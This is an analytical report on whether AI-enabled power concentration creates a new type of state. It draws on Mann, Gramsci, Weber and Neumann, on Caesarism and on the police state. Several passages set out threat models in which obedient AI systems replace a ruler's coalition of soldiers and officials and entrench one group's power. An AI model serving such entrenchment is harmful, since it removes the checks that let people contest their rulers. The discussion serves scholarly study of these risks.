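# Whether AI-enabled power concentration creates a new type of state or extends existing ones

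## How to tell a new type of state from a stronger old one

AI lets a government watch, administer and coerce a population with fewer people, and scholars disagree about whether such a state is a new kind or an old kind with better tools. In Texas Public Radio's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore describes a new kind of state, run largely by corporations and machinery, that is replacing liberal democracy. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, hold that AI systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices, cut their cost and make it harder to see who is accountable, but do not originate them.

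Technology alone cannot show whether a state is a new type, because very different states use similar tools. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in the United Kingdom and a policing platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, they found the same features that help authoritarian rule, though in different mixtures. These were administrative data that police can repurpose, gaps in regulation, and human review that is only nominal. The researchers had expected these features to vary a lot between the two kinds of state.

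Whether a state is a new type or a stronger old one determines how much of what historians know about dictatorships still applies to it. Dictators have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or officials stopped turning up for work. If a state no longer needs soldiers or officials, those cases are a poor guide to its future.

### State, regime and government

Most definitions of the state go back to the German sociologist Max Weber. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) breaks Weber's definition into four elements: a distinct set of institutions and staff, a centre from which political relations radiate, a bounded territory, and a monopoly on making binding rules, backed by a monopoly on physical violence. A regime is the set of rules, written or not, that determines who gets to run those institutions and how. A government is whoever currently runs them. After Francisco Franco died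 in 1975, Spain changed regime, going from dictatorship to democracy within a few years, but much of the state remained, including many of the same judges, policemen and tax offices. Spain has since had many governments under the same democratic regime.

The distinction between state and regime matters here because AI usually enters through the state, for example in a police database or a benefits office, while most of the alarm is about the regime. Slater and Fenner (2011) argue in *State Power and Staying Power* that authoritarian regimes last mainly because of the state apparatus underneath them, which coerces rivals, extracts revenue, registers citizens and makes people dependent on it. AI could plausibly help with all of that. A regime might then survive for decades longer than it otherwise would without becoming a different kind of regime, so durability is weak evidence of novelty.

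### What AI-enabled power concentration means

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines the extreme case as one in which AI enables a single actor or small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes structurally entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A case must meet all three components of this definition.

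- **Acquisition.** AI has to be what gives the actor the power. Perhaps only a few people have access to the best models, or to the chips and data centres that run them. Or a government combines AI that many others have with something they lack, such as a large security service.
- **Disempowerment.** The actor has to use the power to disempower most people, whether by political repression, by taking over the economy, by force or by controlling what people can find out.
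- **Entrenchment.** The disempowerment has to stick. Heads of state have always leaned on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a coup, and Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could do that coalition's work. They also point out that ordinary people have kept some hold on their rulers because states needed their labour, their military service and their cooperation, and automation could weaken each of these.

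A dictator who buys facial recognition and uses it to jail the opposition has met the conditions of acquisition and disempowerment, but he has not met the condition of entrenchment if the army can still remove him.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* uses a stricter definition, which requires that a small number of people end up making all the important decisions about the future. A small group that used AI to seize one national government would not yet meet it, because no single government makes all of those decisions. That definition is too strict for a question about states. In this report, AI-enabled power concentration means a process in which AI lets one person or a small group gain power that others can no longer effectively contest, and it can happen in a single country.

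None of these definitions settles whether the resulting state is new. Stead and Hobbs write that AI could increase existing forms of power concentration or introduce new ones, but do not elaborate.

### What classifications of states sort by

In the *Politics*, Aristotle sorted constitutions by how many people rule (one, a few or many) and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves. This gave him six forms, ranging from kingship and tyranny, where one person rules, to polity and democracy, where many do. Modern political scientists classify dictatorships in much the same way, by who rules. The datasets from Barbara Geddes and her colleagues distinguish regimes where a single leader dominates from those where a party, a military or a royal family is in control.

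Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) treats monarchy and despotism as different types of state, although one person rules in both. A monarch governs by fixed laws and through nobles, courts and towns that stand between him and his subjects, while a despot governs by will and whim. Two states with the same number of rulers can therefore be of different types if their institutions are arranged differently.

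David Hume observed in 1741 that a tyrant can force his subjects to obey, but has to keep the willing support of the soldiers who do the forcing. Political scientists now use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler must keep.

Put together, these approaches give three questions to ask about any state:

1. Who rules, and by what title? (A title is the ground on which rulers claim the right to rule: birth, election, conquest, the mission of a party.)
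2. How are the institutions arranged, and does law bind them?
3. Whose cooperation does rule depend on?

Two states are of the same type if these questions have the same answers for both. A state changes type when at least one answer changes, and it is extended when it becomes stronger, cheaper to run or wider in reach while the answers stay the same. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci made a similar distinction in the 1930s between a new type of state and the growth of the old one.

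A state can change type without becoming a new type, though. When generals overthrow an elected government, the answer to "who rules?" changes overnight, but the result is a military dictatorship, a type that has existed many times before. Anyone who claims that AI creates a *new* type of state must also show that no earlier state combined the answers in that way.

These three questions are a working standard, and other scholars may reasonably draw the line elsewhere, as some already do. Törnberg (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the state*, argues that moving from statistics to AI fundamentally changes how a state sees its subjects, with patterns replacing variables, associations replacing rules and sensors replacing surveys. Lepore also sorts states by their form of knowledge, according to *Rule by automation*, Szalai's (2026) review of her book. Monarchies and theocracies revolve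 around mystery, republics around facts, and what she calls the Artificial State around data and prediction. On this view, a new way of knowing the population could by itself create a new type of state, whereas the three questions require that power move as well. A tax office that replaces its surveys with a neural network, for example, may see taxpayers very differently, but it would not meet this standard if it still answered to the same minister.

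Lepore's larger claim, if true, would pass the test. Lepore (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, writes of "government without consent, even government without humans", which would change all three answers at once. But Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* reports that, on her account, a handful of billionaires steer the apparently machine-driven state. In that case the answer to "who rules?" is a few rich men, a form of rule Aristotle called oligarchy. Szalai adds that Lepore herself considers the dynamics extremely old, with the algorithm replacing divine right as the thing ordinary people cannot look into.

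Sania and colleagues explicitly study authoritarianism as a set of practices rather than a class of regime. Old practices can turn up in a new type of state, so the two sides contradict each other less than they appear to.

### Mann's two powers

Mann's distinction between two senses of "state power" is the most useful tool for separating a state's strength from its type. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Mann illustrates it with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed, but only if the person is at hand. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions across the territory. A Chinese emperor, who in principle owned all of China and could do as he liked with anyone in it, had a great deal of despotic power but rather little infrastructural power.

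Despots in the past could execute a rival, but usually the rival was out of reach. Mann estimates that in the Near East before Alexander the Great, an army could march at most 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies, and that the limit stayed below about 100 miles until the eighteenth century. Beyond that range, even the most powerful despot had to bargain with local notables and rule through them. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot execute a rival, but the state taxes wages at source, keeps a file on everybody and can enforce its will almost anywhere within the day. Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann, describes this as the difference between power "over" society and power "through" it.

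Mann treats the two powers as separate dimensions and crosses them, which gives four forms of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (today's capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Assyria, Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Suppose an authoritarian state already registers every resident and can get police to any town by evening. If it then uses AI to recognize faces on every street and read every message, its infrastructural power grows, but that power and its despotic power were both already high, so it stays in the same cell. A democracy that buys the same equipment also stays in its cell, the bureaucratic one, as long as voters and courts can still stop the ministers who use it. If the ministers escaped that control, the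 state would move to the authoritarian cell. That would be a very bad change of type, but not a new type, since Mann's examples of it come from the 1930s.

History mostly supports the idea that new techniques extend existing types of state. Mann examines literacy, coinage, standard weights, roads and the telegraph, and concludes that none of them necessarily changes the relationship between a state and its society. One reason is that states fail to keep these techniques to themselves. Scribes in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamia developed writing to keep accounts, and it later helped sustain the first empires. By about 1000 BC, traders and village priests were using an easier alphabetic script, and their power came to rival that of the empires. The logistical reach of Western states has grown exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, but Mann judged that they were still about as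 strong, relative to the capitalist class, as before.

AI might not spread in this way. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These are companies, though, not states, and Hadshar allows that a boom in the number of leading AI companies could put equally powerful systems in more hands.

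Mann's own account of the leak gives a further reason for doubt, because it ran through people. Officers took land grants and officials turned their posts into private property, so the state lost resources to its own agents. Software does not take resources for itself in this way, though the people who run it might. Mann already thought that the Soviet Union had partly escaped this pattern. It controlled its provincial agents in a way no earlier state could, and he called its centralising tendencies "novel in form as well as extent". He wondered whether a state that acquired every institution of control could keep what it had acquired, but did not claim to know.

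### Where the table is too coarse

The table shows that more reach alone does not change a state's type. It cannot show that AI changes nothing else, because all four of its cells already have historical examples, and anyone who uses it must classify every future state as an existing type.

"High" infrastructural power is also a broad category. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably traded some infrastructural power for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. In *State Infrastructural Power*, Soifer (2008) complains that scholars rarely measure the concept precisely, and separates it into the central state's capabilities, its reach across the territory, and its effect on society. AI could raise one of these and not the others. For example, a ministry with excellent AI models in the capital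 but no working population register in the provinces would have high capability but limited reach.

The two powers are also less independent than the table's layout suggests. Mann says that greater infrastructural power makes despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, more likely. Tarrow (2018), in *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, goes further, arguing that the main danger to American democracy in wartime is that officials use the state's infrastructural channels for despotic ends, more than that the state as a whole turns despotic. A state could be bureaucratic towards most of its citizens and despotic towards one minority, but the table puts each state in only one category.

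The biggest gap in Mann's table is that neither axis records how many people a ruler needs to cooperate, or which ones. The Soviet leadership, which needed a vast staff of officials, soldiers and informers, belongs in the authoritarian cell. A ruler who did the same work with software and a few hundred engineers would belong there too. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads an undertaking of that size has to convince the workforce that what it is doing is at least acceptable. An AI workforce could remove that need without changing where the state falls in Mann's table.

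### When a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

Someone who believes that AI creates a new type of state can object that this argument underrates differences of degree, because a large enough difference of degree becomes a difference in kind. A state whose army can march 70 miles and a state that can reach any house by evening differ only in range, yet life under them is hardly comparable. *States, Ancient and Modern* (Mann, 1977) gives this objection some support by arguing that the relationship between state and society changed dramatically with industrial capitalism, which arrived gradually.

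The objection is correct, but a difference of degree, however large, becomes a difference of kind only when it changes the answer to one of the three questions. In the example of the marching army, range mattered because of the local notables. While a ruler still had to bargain with them, extra range only strengthened an old type of state. Once he could do without them, his rule depended on different people, which made the state a new type.

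Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 police to hold the capital, and software cuts that to 50,000. The police can still bring him down by refusing to work. Perhaps they still can if the number falls to 500. But if he can replace all 500 the same day, their refusal no longer threatens him, and he depends instead on whoever keeps the machines running. The important change is that he can replace the police so quickly, although the largest drop in numbers came earlier.

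This reply has a weakness, because whether an answer has changed depends on how finely it is stated. If rule depends on "the people who operate the means of force", the answer is the same for Roman guardsmen and software engineers, and nothing will ever count as new. If it depends on "infantry", the invention of the tank created a new type of state, which is implausible. The sensible level is probably the one that older classifications used: the army, the party, the royal house, the officials, the taxpayers. The answer has changed when a group at that level could once end a ruler's hold on power by refusing to cooperate and no longer can.

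Dependence comes in degrees too, so some states will be hard to classify, and careful people will disagree about them. Historians have the same difficulty with Rome under Augustus, who kept the offices of the republic running while he commanded its armies.

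## Caesarism: one leader above the existing institutions

Caesarism is rule by one leader who stands above the existing institutions and claims the direct support of the people or the army. The French writer Auguste Romieu popularized the word in his 1850 book *The Age of the Caesars*, and a year later Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, seized power in Paris. Political writers then argued for decades about whether such a leader founds a new type of state or takes over the old one. People are now having largely the same argument about AI.

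A Caesar usually comes to power in four steps. Rival forces block each other, so nobody can govern through the normal institutions. A leader offers himself as arbiter between them. He then gains a claim to rule that no rival can match, through the cheers of his soldiers, a mass oath or a plebiscite (a national yes-or-no vote on a question the government has written). Finally, an army, officials and police give him the means to rule. The claim and the means reinforce each other, because a soldier who thinks the whole country supports the leader is less likely to disobey him, and a leader with soldiers can make sure he wins the vote.

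### Augustus and the soldiers' pay

By the first century BC, Roman politicians often blocked each other from governing, and generals settled the resulting disputes with armies whose soldiers relied on their commanders for land after discharge. After Julius Caesar was murdered in 44 BC, his heir Octavian fought more than a decade of civil wars, and by 30 BC no rival had an army left.

Octavian already had a form of acclaim by then, because the people of Italy had sworn him a personal oath of allegiance in 32 BC, before the last campaign against Mark Antony. He later wrote that they swore it voluntarily, but soldiers were nearby and the people had little choice.

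In 27 BC Octavian formally handed the state back to the Senate and people. In return, the Senate named him Augustus and gave him command of the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. Consuls still took office every year, the Senate still met, and Augustus claimed to have no more official power than his colleagues in each office.

But the soldiers now depended on him for their money. In AD 6 he set up a military treasury, funded with 170 million sesterces of his own and two new taxes, on inheritances and on auction sales. A legionary who completed his service could expect 12,000 sesterces, more than thirteen years' pay, which no other general could offer.

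Rome had nearly the same offices in AD 10 as in 60 BC, but it had become a different type of state. A few dozen noble families had once competed for office and command, and now one man ruled for life and depended on soldiers whom he paid. It is harder to say whether this type was new, because the Greek-speaking kings of Egypt and Syria had ruled through paid armies for centuries. A state that adopts AI could similarly keep its parliament, courts and ministries while one person came to control the systems that do their work. The survival of those institutions would therefore be weak evidence that the type of state had not changed.

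### Napoleon III and the machine he inherited

In France in 1851, parliament was deadlocked. The monarchist majority in the National Assembly could not agree on which royal family the king should come from, and the republicans wanted no king. In 1850 the majority had also taken the vote away from about three million men. Louis-Napoleon had won the presidency in 1848 with about 74 per cent of the vote, but the constitution barred him from standing again, and the Assembly failed to reach the three-quarters majority needed to change it.

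Before dawn on 2 December 1851, troops occupied the Assembly and police arrested its leading members. Louis-Napoleon restored the vote to all men, which let him pose as the people's defender against the deputies, and then asked voters to approve what he had done. About 7.4 million voted yes and 640,000 voted no. In November 1852 a second plebiscite made him Emperor Napoleon III by about 7.8 million votes to 250,000.

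Neither vote was free. By the time civilians voted in the first one, the army had crushed uprisings in the provinces, much of the country was under martial law, and soldiers had already voted in open registers. The ballot offered no alternative to him. Still, he had won a real election by a wide margin three years earlier, so the figures probably reflect considerable real support as well as fear.

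Louis Bonaparte took over a state that already existed. Since 1800 a prefect chosen by the government in Paris had run each of France's departments, and the prefects now worked for him. Karl Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), counted more than half a million officials and about as many soldiers. He wrote that "all revolutions perfected this machine instead of breaking it". The absolute monarchs had begun it, the Revolution had centralised it, Napoleon I had completed it, and later governments kept adding to it, because every party that won power treated it as the prize.

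Marx's argument largely applies to AI. Elected governments build population databases and automated benefit systems for ordinary reasons, and whoever takes power next inherits them. A Caesar might then consolidate his rule in months instead of years. But a ruler who has only taken over these systems has extended the existing state.

The other half of Marx's argument is about class. As Teso explains in *Patrimonial Bonapartism*, an essay on present-day American politics, Marx thought that the workers were strong enough to threaten the property owners but too weak to take power, while the owners were too divided to rule. Bonaparte took power when neither class could. He was politically independent of the owners, whom he taxed and disciplined, but he also protected their property and crushed the workers' movement.

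### Gramsci's account

Antonio Gramsci wrote his notes on Caesarism in prison between 1932 and 1934, when Italian fascists liked to compare Mussolini with Caesar. *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* describes a progressive force A fighting a reactionary force B. Either may win, but they may also be so evenly balanced that continuing the fight would destroy both. A third force C then intervenes from outside and subdues what is left of them. Gramsci's example is Italy after the death of Lorenzo de' Medici in 1492, when foreign powers came to dominate the peninsula. In Caesarism, a "great personality" is given the task of arbitrating between the opposing forces.

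For Gramsci, Caesarism is progressive when it helps the progressive force (A) to win and reactionary when it helps the reactionary force (B), though either victory involves compromises. He counted Caesar and Napoleon I as progressive, and Napoleon III and Bismarck as reactionary. The translation on MR Online uses "regressive" instead of "reactionary", as do many later writers.

He then asked whether each leader had changed the type of state. He called the Caesarism of Caesar and Napoleon I "quantitative/qualitative" because it marked the "passage from one type of State to another", with innovations so numerous and of such a kind that they amounted to a complete revolution. He considered Napoleon III's Caesarism only quantitative, because the same type of state went on evolving "along unbroken lines".

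His reasons concern the opposing forces. Under Caesar and Napoleon I, the two sides were hostile but could eventually merge, and to some extent they did. In the France of Napoleon III, the ruling class had split into four factions (two royalist, one Bonapartist, one republican), which gave the opposition an early opportunity. Gramsci considered this a temporary political failure. The existing form of society could still develop, and Napoleon III represented its remaining possibilities.

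Gramsci thought modern Caesarism resembled that of Napoleon III more than that of Caesar, except that the two sides can no longer merge at all. The ruling side survives by keeping its rival weak, which is why he called modern Caesarism "more a police than a military system". A would-be Caesar no longer needs a large-scale military coup, since he can bribe or terrorise the officials of parties and trade unions. Gramsci also counted whole political parties among the organs that keep order, because they too do investigative and preventive work.

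This part of Gramsci's account bears most on AI. A ruler who survives by keeping the opposition weak needs to know who its organisers are and which of them he can frighten or bribe, and AI makes that information easier to get. On Gramsci's reasoning, though, this would make modern Caesarism more efficient without changing the type of state.

Gramsci also thought that Caesarism could exist without a Caesar. His example was Britain's National Government of 1931, in which the former Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald headed a mostly Conservative majority. He described every coalition government as a first stage of Caesarism. This seems too broad to be useful, because the term would no longer distinguish a state in trouble from one with a routine coalition in a working parliament.

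He called the scheme of A, B and C a generic hypothesis that needs filling in case by case, and warned against explaining everything by the balance between the main forces. He wrote that nobody could understand the coup of 1851 without looking at the French army and the peasantry. Deadlock also doesn't always produce a Caesar. He thought that during the Dreyfus affair, the scandal over a Jewish officer whom a French court had wrongly convicted of treason, part of the ruling bloc joined with reformist socialists and stopped a Caesar from emerging.

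### Applying Gramsci's criterion without class

Gramsci's criterion for a revolution was whether the innovations were numerous enough and of the right kind. This is harder to apply than it first appears, because he gave no threshold for the number and based his idea of the right kind on his theory of class. In that theory, a state was of a new type when a different form of society stood behind it, with a different class on top.

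If the three questions about title, institutions and dependence replace class as the test, the verdict stays the same for Augustus and Napoleon I but changes for Napoleon III. By the end of 1852, France had gone from having a president whom an elected Assembly could block to having an emperor who no longer needed the deputies' cooperation, so at least two of the answers had changed. The state had therefore changed type, but the type wasn't new, because Napoleon I had already ruled through plebiscites, prefects and the army.

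So the criterion loses something when class is removed. A Marxist would expect this because, as Cutrone argues in *Bonapartism is not Bonaparte*, liberal theories of Bonapartism are about the strong leader's character, while the Marxist theory is about the role of the state in capitalism. The three questions are about whose refusal could bring the ruler down, not really about the ruler's character. But they do not explain why France was deadlocked in 1851, which Marx's theory at least tries to do.

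One part of Gramsci's account, his point about merging, can be applied without reference to class. Historians can check whether a ruler brought the warring sides into one governing group or only suppressed one of them. Augustus recruited notables from the Italian towns to govern alongside the old senatorial families. Napoleon I employed former revolutionaries and returned émigrés in the same administration. Most of the AI tools in this debate, such as face recognition and message monitoring, help a ruler suppress an opposition but not bring it into government, so a Caesar who relied on them would resemble Napoleon III more than Augustus.

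A Marxist could still argue that AI would create a new type of state. If machines did most of the work, the owners would no longer need the workers whose resistance had produced the deadlock. That would change the form of society itself, so by Gramsci's reasoning the state built on it would also be a new type.

### Weber, Neumann and Spengler

Max Weber thought every mass democracy tends toward Caesarism. In *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918), he argued that once everyone can vote, a leader rises by winning the trust of the masses through demagogy, rather than by proving himself among a small circle of notables, as he once would have. He considered the plebiscite the typical Caesarist technique. His examples included William Gladstone, the British prime minister who won elections by speaking directly to huge crowds while a party machine got out the vote.

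Nobody thinks Gladstone founded a new type of state. For Weber, what mattered was a working parliament that could supervise the leader, protect civil rights against him and remove him peacefully once the masses lost faith in him. Under Weber's version of the test, a leader with a mass following is normal, and the state changes when nobody can remove him.

Franz Neumann, a German lawyer who had fled the Nazis, drew the line in terms of what a dictator needs. His *Notes on the Theory of Dictatorship*, which appeared in 1957 after his death, sorts dictatorships into three kinds:

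| Kind | What the dictator relies on |
|---|---|
| Simple | The ordinary means of coercion: army, police, officials, courts |
| Caesaristic | Those means, plus popular support that he has to build |
| Totalitarian | Both, plus control of education, communications, the economy and private life |

Caesarism is the middle category in Neumann's classification of dictatorships. A caesaristic dictator cannot ignore popular opinion, because he needed a mass following to take power or needs one to keep it, whereas a simple dictator can ignore it as long as people are politically passive. Neumann's categories overlap with the third question, about whose cooperation rule depends on, and using them does not require accepting a theory of class.

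In *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922), Oswald Spengler argued that every civilisation passes through the same cycle and ends in Caesarism, after money has undermined democracy and force has then broken the power of money. He expected Caesarism in the West between 2000 and 2200, which partly explains why people still quote him. In *Kings of Capital*, an essay on the American right, Toscano adds that Spengler expected some Caesars to come from business and named the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes as an example.

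Spengler predicts a form of government without explaining it. His cycle gives a rough date but does not identify which forces will block each other, whose army will obey the winner or why one country gets a Caesar and its neighbour does not. A strongman's appearance seems to confirm the theory, but the absence of one does not refute it, because he could still appear later. Gramsci's scheme is vague in places, but one can at least examine a country and find that the balance he describes is absent.

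### What writers of 2025 and 2026 say is new

Several recent writers have brought these words back, and they disagree about where in the process AI comes in.

Some of them think AI helps cause the crisis. Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026) that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone else. He points out that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon spoke at the same meeting in Washington in September 2026, and that the idea of a government captured by a few corrupt oligarchs had dominated the midterm campaign. But he describes resentment rather than two forces blocking each other, and that resentment could just as easily produce a law.

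The columnist James Poulos gives a more dramatic version in The Blaze's *Will America need a Caesar?* (2026). He thinks that if the political order failed and people felt they had to submit either to a machine or to a man who promised to protect them from it, they might well choose the man. He reports on a debate at San Francisco's Hamilton Society where the audience rejected the motion that America needs a Caesar by 56 per cent to 44, although the debate had moved opinion five points towards it. Poulos also claims that AI offers a lone ruler near-divine control over information, movement, behaviour and even thought, which no ancient emperor had. He is right about the emperors, but he does not show that any ruler has such control now, and control of people's thoughts is a much bigger claim than control of their movements.

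Other writers focus on how the leader gains authority. In *Tech-Patrimonialism*, Ebner (2026), who studies extremism at Oxford, claims to identify a new form of governance. Patrimonialism is Weber's term for rule in which officials owe loyalty to the ruler personally and the state is treated as his household. In Ebner's account, social media and AI build up the leader's image and track dissidents, so that people come to trust the leader instead of the institutions.

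Ebner's examples are real, but they mostly show older practices at larger scale. Supporters of Rodrigo Duterte ran large numbers of fake accounts before the 2016 Philippine election, and Donald Trump's campaign used a machine-learning system called Campaign Nucleus to divide voters into small groups by psychological profile and send each group its own messages. Police in Moscow have used face-recognition cameras to help detain people who attended banned rallies. Ebner herself calls patrimonialism one of the oldest and most common forms of governance. Adding "tech" to the term indicates that the ruler has better tools, but the essay does not identify any person or group whose cooperation he used to need and no longer does.

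*Technological Caesarism* (2026), published in Catalonia's *Revista IDEES*, makes a different and in some ways stronger claim. Its Caesar is a set of companies, with the data-analysis firm Palantir as the main example. Such a firm starts with a small contract at a public body and expands its role until the body cannot function without it. The essay argues that efficiency and security then replace democratic procedure as the justification for power, while parliaments and ministries continue to operate but lose their real power. This is close to Gramsci's Caesarism without a Caesar, and it would change two of the three answers: what gives rulers the right to rule, and whom they depend on.

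It is less clear that this has happened anywhere. A government that depends on a supplier is in a weak bargaining position, but the supplier does not rule until it can overrule the government on something the government cares about, and Revista IDEES gives no such case. Toscano observes that the big technology companies also rely on the state, both to deregulate them and to hire them. Contractors have taken over states before. Milan hired the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza to defend it in 1447, and by 1450 he was its duke. His example suggests that if a software company took over a state, the result could be an existing type of state with a new kind of ruler.

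Teso and *Trumpism*, from the Australian journal Links, both describe Trump's presidency as "patrimonial Bonapartism", and neither gives AI any part in it. They say that the American executive has gained independence from the main business factions and is filling the administration with personal loyalists. Teso singles out Schedule F, an order that turns tens of thousands of senior civil-service posts into political appointments that the president can end at will. He does not think this mixture of personal clients and a strong executive is new, since he also finds it in the France of Napoleon III. If he is right, a state can go a long way towards Caesarism without AI.

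Teso also notices a tension in his own concept that matters more for AI than he says. Napoleon III's administration worked because its officials followed rules. A patrimonial ruler replaces such officials with loyalists, which makes the administration worse. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Able subordinates threaten dictators, who therefore tend to hire mediocre ones and govern badly.

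In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky summarises an argument that he and the security expert Bruce Schneier make about this trade-off. AI could let a ruler watch his subordinates more closely or replace them with machines that have no ambitions of their own. If that worked, his administration could be both personally loyal and competent, which no Caesar has managed for long. This is a better candidate for something new than anything in the essays on technological Caesarism. But Gunitsky doubts that it will work, because AI systems still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists, although one prominent researcher told him that the systems would soon need no staff.

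Patrimonial states also tend to collapse when the ruler dies, because officials who were loyal to him owe nothing to his successor. AI does not obviously fix this. Software could take orders from whoever inherits the passwords, but several people may claim to be the heir, and the software cannot make the others accept the one who logs in first.

### Whether a Caesar with AI still needs acclaim

Acclaim has given Caesars legitimacy to set against that of rival institutions, such as an Assembly that voters had also elected. It has also given officers and officials reason to expect that everyone around them would obey, which made refusing risky.

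AI helps leaders win acclaim. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes political players who already use it to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. A government that wanted a plebiscite could use the same methods to find the wording that would get the most votes and to send each voter a different argument for it. AI also reduces the number of people needed to produce propaganda. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters are not real people. Gunitsky points out that such presenters will never protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live news programme with an anti-war sign.

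The ruler still needs an audience that believes him, so all of this extends Caesarism rather than replacing it. It may even make acclaim less useful to him. The plebiscites of 1851 and 1852 impressed French officials partly because millions of real men had voted. If officers come to assume that bots produce most of the cheering, the cheering will be weak evidence that the country would back the leader, and they may start to wonder whether it would. This is a guess about how people would react, but rulers who fake support have to worry about it.

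AI could arguably free a Caesar from needing acclaim at all, by replacing the people he rules through. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, as Stead and Hobbs do, that obedient AI could do the work of the coalition that might otherwise desert a dictator. The dictator would then have few officers or officials left to impress with acclaim.

Napoleon III's fall shows that popular support did little to protect him once he had lost his army. In May 1870 he held a third plebiscite, on a set of liberal reforms, and won it by about 7.4 million votes to 1.6 million. On 2 September the Prussians captured him with his army at Sedan, and two days later a crowd in Paris and the republican deputies declared the empire over.

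Dictators have ruled without popular acclaim before, including Neumann's simple dictators and many military juntas. If a Caesar used AI so that he no longer had to care about his popularity, his rule would, in Neumann's terms, revert from a caesaristic dictatorship to a simple one. But a simple dictator still needs soldiers, police and officials to obey him, and Neumann's classification doesn't include a dictator who needs neither their obedience nor popular support.

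## Police states: when the police stop answering to the law

A dictator controls his police more firmly when no judge or minister can overrule them. In a police state, law no longer binds the police or the administration. The English term copies the German *Polizeistaat*, which originally meant a milder kind of state, one that regulated all of life for the common good. In both kinds of state, people had nowhere to appeal.

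### Prussia and the right to appeal

In early modern German, *Policey* meant good order in general. Princes and town councils issued police ordinances about begging, the price of bread, fire precautions and how much a family could spend on a wedding. Harter (2010) suggests that "good police" in this sense was a prototype of human security, the modern idea that people need protection from want as well as violence.

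Prussia built its state on this idea. In *The Police-State* (1968), the political scientist Brian Chapman explains that the Thirty Years War convinced Prussia's leaders that only a disciplined, tightly controlled and economically self-sufficient state could survive. They set out to break the aristocracy's feudal power, and created a large army and a civil service that obeyed the ruler in everything.

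In *The Dual State* (1941), Ernst Fraenkel says the Prussian aristocracy was well compensated for the power it gave up. He describes a bargain of 1653 in which the nobles kept serfdom and their own courts, while the ruler got his standing army. Royal administration stopped at the district magistrate, and most Prussians were subject to their landlord's courts rather than the king's. So the state that supposedly regulated everything had little direct contact with most of its subjects. In Mann's terms, it had more despotic than infrastructural power.

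People with complaints against the king's officials soon found that they had no right of appeal on political questions. In 1747 Frederick the Great's justice minister wrote a rule that ordinary courts should hear all complaints, even those against the state or the treasury. But a 1749 regulation excluded anything that touched the state's economic or political affairs, however slightly.

Liberals set against this the ideal of the *Rechtsstaat*, a state in which law binds officials and courts can enforce it against them. Prussia moved towards the ideal and away from it several times. Its legal code of 1794 limited the police to averting danger and keeping order, but a decree of 1808 gave them back the "positive" care of people's welfare. The decree's architect recognised that the police could now interfere in lawful activities. By 1842 a citizen could challenge a police order in court only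 if a higher official had already declared it illegal.

The revolutionaries of 1848 wanted ordinary courts to judge everything the state did. They lost, and Prussia later set up separate administrative courts instead. *Formalizing the Rule of Law in Prussia* (Ledford, 2008) studies the highest of these from 1876 to 1914. It also recalls that the historian Leonard Krieger harshly criticized German liberals for compromising with an authoritarian state, and was especially scornful of the Rechtsstaat, or state bound by law. A Rechtsstaat doesn't have to be a democracy, but Krieger had a point. The Crown still controlled the army and could declare martial law, so Prussia's Rechtsstaat left out the part of the state that mattered most in a crisis.

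### How the Gestapo escaped the courts

Chapman distinguished three kinds of police state. In a traditional police state, such as Prussia, the police are one branch of an obedient administration. In a modern police state, the political police become an independent institution that the courts cannot control and that the army and civil service accept as an equal. In a totalitarian police state, the police also decide the regime's ideology. Germany went from a republic to a totalitarian police state in about a decade.

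The Gestapo grew out of a Berlin police department that had handled political crime under the Weimar Republic, within clear constitutional limits. *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945*, a history of the Gestapo, describes how Hermann Göring, who ran the Prussian government, made this department into a separate secret police in April 1933.

By then the police had gained most of their new powers. After a Dutch communist set fire to the parliament building in February 1933, an emergency decree suspended the main civil rights "until further notice". The purpose stated in its preamble was to prevent communist violence. That November, a Berlin court ruled that all attacks on public order were communist "in a broader sense". Fraenkel found officials using the decree against a children's charity and a Protestant nursing association, both of which were competing with Nazi-run organisations.

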